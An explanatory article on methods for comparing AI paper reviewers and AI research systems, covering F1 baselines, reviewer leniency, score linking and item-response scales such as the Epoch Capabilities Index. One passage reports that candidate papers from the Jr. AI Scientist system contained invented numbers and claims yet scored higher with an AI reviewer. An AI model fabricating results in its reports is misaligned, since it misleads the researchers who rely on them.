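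The F1 score combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that were correct with the share of accepted papers it found. The score depends heavily on the pool of papers: accepting every paper in the ICLR set would give an F1 score of 0.52, higher than the human committee's 0.49 at NeurIPS. The AI reviewer's lead on this measure is therefore no evidence that it reviews better than people do.

Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of papers differ and say no closer comparison is possible with public data. They add that the accepted ICLR papers were final versions, while the rejected ones were original submissions. The extra polish could have helped an AI reviewer tell them apart. A fair test would give the AI reviewer the same papers that two human committees had judged.

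*GUIDE* (2025), a project on AI advice about research ideas, uses the same human baseline but calls it only a rough reference, because NeurIPS 2021 accepted 24.5% of papers and ICLR 2025 accepted 31.7%. It also ran The AI Scientist's reviewing program with three other language models, which accepted 17.1%, 69.2% and 85.4% of the papers. A verdict from "the AI Scientist reviewer" therefore means little unless the report names the model.

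### Comparing systems that write papers

Researchers can have one AI reviewer score papers from every system, instead of linking venues. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) did this in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* with DeepReviewer, an AI model that scores papers from 1 to 10.

| System | Papers | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.50 and 3.25 |
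| AI Researcher | 7 | 3.25 | 2.50 and 4.25 |
| AI Scientist-v1 | 10 | 3.30 | 2.00 and 4.25 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 3.92 | 3.00 and 5.00 |
| Zochi | 2 | 4.50 | 4.00 and 5.00 |
| Jr. AI Scientist | 3 | 5.75 | 5.00 and 6.25 |

Using a single judge removes differences in severity, but the samples are tiny. The 95% t interval for Jr. AI Scientist's average score runs from 4.1 to 7.4, so its lead over Zochi could be due to chance. Its lead over AI Scientist-v1 is more convincing, because its lowest score is higher than all ten of AI Scientist-v1's scores.

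Selection also raises Jr. AI Scientist's score of 5.75. The system starts from an existing paper and its code and tries to improve on the method. It wrote six papers from each of three starting papers. One of the researchers picked the best paper from each six, and those three averaged 5.75, while all 18 averaged 5.30. Other systems' developers may also have selected their public papers, but outsiders can't tell how strictly, so neither average is fully comparable with those systems' scores. The 18 papers also come from only three starting papers, in two research fields.

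The researcher did not always choose the paper with the highest score. Two rejected candidates scored 6.25 and 6.50, higher than the chosen paper's 6, but contained more invented numbers and claims. DeepReviewer reads only the paper, whereas the researcher could compare it with the code and the results.

### When AI and human scores are far apart

AI reviewers often give higher scores than people do, and the gap varies by reviewer. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three AI models review the same versions of 50 ICLR 2026 papers that the human reviewers had seen.

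| Reviewer | Average score | Correlation with human average | Accepted papers' lead over rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 | – | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Llama 4 | 7.9 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 | 7.9 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The 50 papers can serve as anchors. Based on the published figures, the papers' scores have a standard deviation of about 1.25 points for humans and 1.0 for GPT-5. A linear link converts an 8 from GPT-5 to about 5.8 on the human scale, with a linking error of about 0.2. Scores from Llama 4 and Qwen3 can be converted the same way, but the results would be useless because these models' scores barely predict which papers people prefer. An analyst should check how well two judges' scores correlate before linking them.

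A link based on human-written papers may also fail for AI-written ones. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that the system's papers averaged 5.00 from an AI reviewer and 3.23 from human experts. The human experts did not score the six earlier systems. *FARS* points out that the human ratings of its papers are higher than the AI reviewer's scores for most of those systems. This comparison supports its lead over them only if the AI reviewer is also lenient toward their papers, which is plausible but untested.

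If the judge changes partway through a comparison, a difference between judges can look like progress. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, had an AI system revise 30 ICLR papers, most of them rejected, over five rounds. One chart begins with the human reviewers' average for the original paper and continues with an AI reviewer's scores, so its first step mixes the effect of revision with the change of judge. A second chart avoids this by using the AI reviewer from the start. A separate AI reviewer gave different scores, but its scores also rose steadily, and this is better evidence than the first chart that the revisions helped.

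*Prompt-to-Paper* (Kamran, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) converts an AI judge's scores for bioinformatics papers using approximate averages and standard deviations from ICLR 2023–2025. A score equal to the ICLR average becomes 50, and each standard deviation above it adds 16.7 points. The result determines a letter grade and a suggested tier of venue. If those averages come from human reviewers, the conversion counts the judge's leniency as quality. With a judge as lenient as GPT-5 was in the study by Fichtl and colleagues, an average ICLR paper would get about 83 instead of 50. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to run the same judge on a sample of ICLR papers and use the average and standard deviation of those scores. Even then, machine learning standards may not suit bioinformatics.

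### A common scale for many benchmarks

Different benchmarks have no questions in common, but many of the same AI models are tested on them. Item response models, which come from educational testing, use this overlap to estimate each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The many-facet Rasch model is a related method that adds a term for judges.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI:

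expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores rise with capability. Software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all 1,324 scores, which come from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

A small invented case shows how the link works. Benchmark X has difficulty 0, and both slopes are 1.

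1. Agent P scores 82% on X, which corresponds to a capability of 1.5.
2. Agent S scores 73% on X, so its capability is 1.0. It also scores 50% on benchmark Y, so Y has difficulty 1.0.
3. Agent Q scores 73% on Y. Its capability is therefore 1.0 above Y's difficulty, or 2.0.

Q is rated more capable than P, although Q scored lower and the two never took the same test. This result depends entirely on S. If S is unusually bad at the kind of task in Y, and an all-round agent of the same capability would have scored 62%, then Y's difficulty is really 0.5 and Q's capability falls to 1.5, the same as P's. Using more shared agents reduces this risk, unless they all have the same weakness.

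Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. Their method underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A company choosing an agent for one kind of work should therefore look at benchmarks for that work instead of the overall index.

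The numbers also have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would fit the data equally well, so Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which is 35% or 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, depending on the version. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, a difference of 15%. Because these percentages depend on the choice of scale, only comparisons between gaps are meaningful, such as whether one model's lead is twice another's.

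New benchmarks are hard to place on a common scale. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores show that the benchmark is difficult but not how difficult, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty in this case. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar statistical model to build a price index for AI services, first fits ten well-covered benchmarks that connect older and newer AI models. It then holds the estimates for those ten fixed, so that a new benchmark with few results can't distort the scale.

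The error bars in the paper by Ho and colleagues show how far one estimate can move before the statistical model's fit gets 5% worse, so they are not 95% confidence intervals. An analyst could test a gap between two AI models by bootstrapping the benchmarks.

Other researchers have checked the index against different scales. *Messier* (2026) fits a simpler statistical model to agents' results on individual tasks and ranks AI models in a similar order. It compares only ranks, which can agree even when the gaps between models are quite different. It also keeps only the most successful scaffold for each model on each benchmark, so its estimates describe each model at its best and are inflated somewhat by luck.

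*Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, repeats part of its analysis on two scales besides Epoch's index. It converts a 12-point gap on Epoch's index into 94.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 5.0 on the Artificial Analysis index by finding the gap at the same percentile among the papers it studied. A different set of papers could give different equivalents.

For open-ended tasks, a benchmark's difficulty on such a scale partly reflects how strictly its judge scores. If the judge changes, the analyst should treat the scores from before and after the change as coming from two separate benchmarks, and link them through agents or reports that both judges scored.
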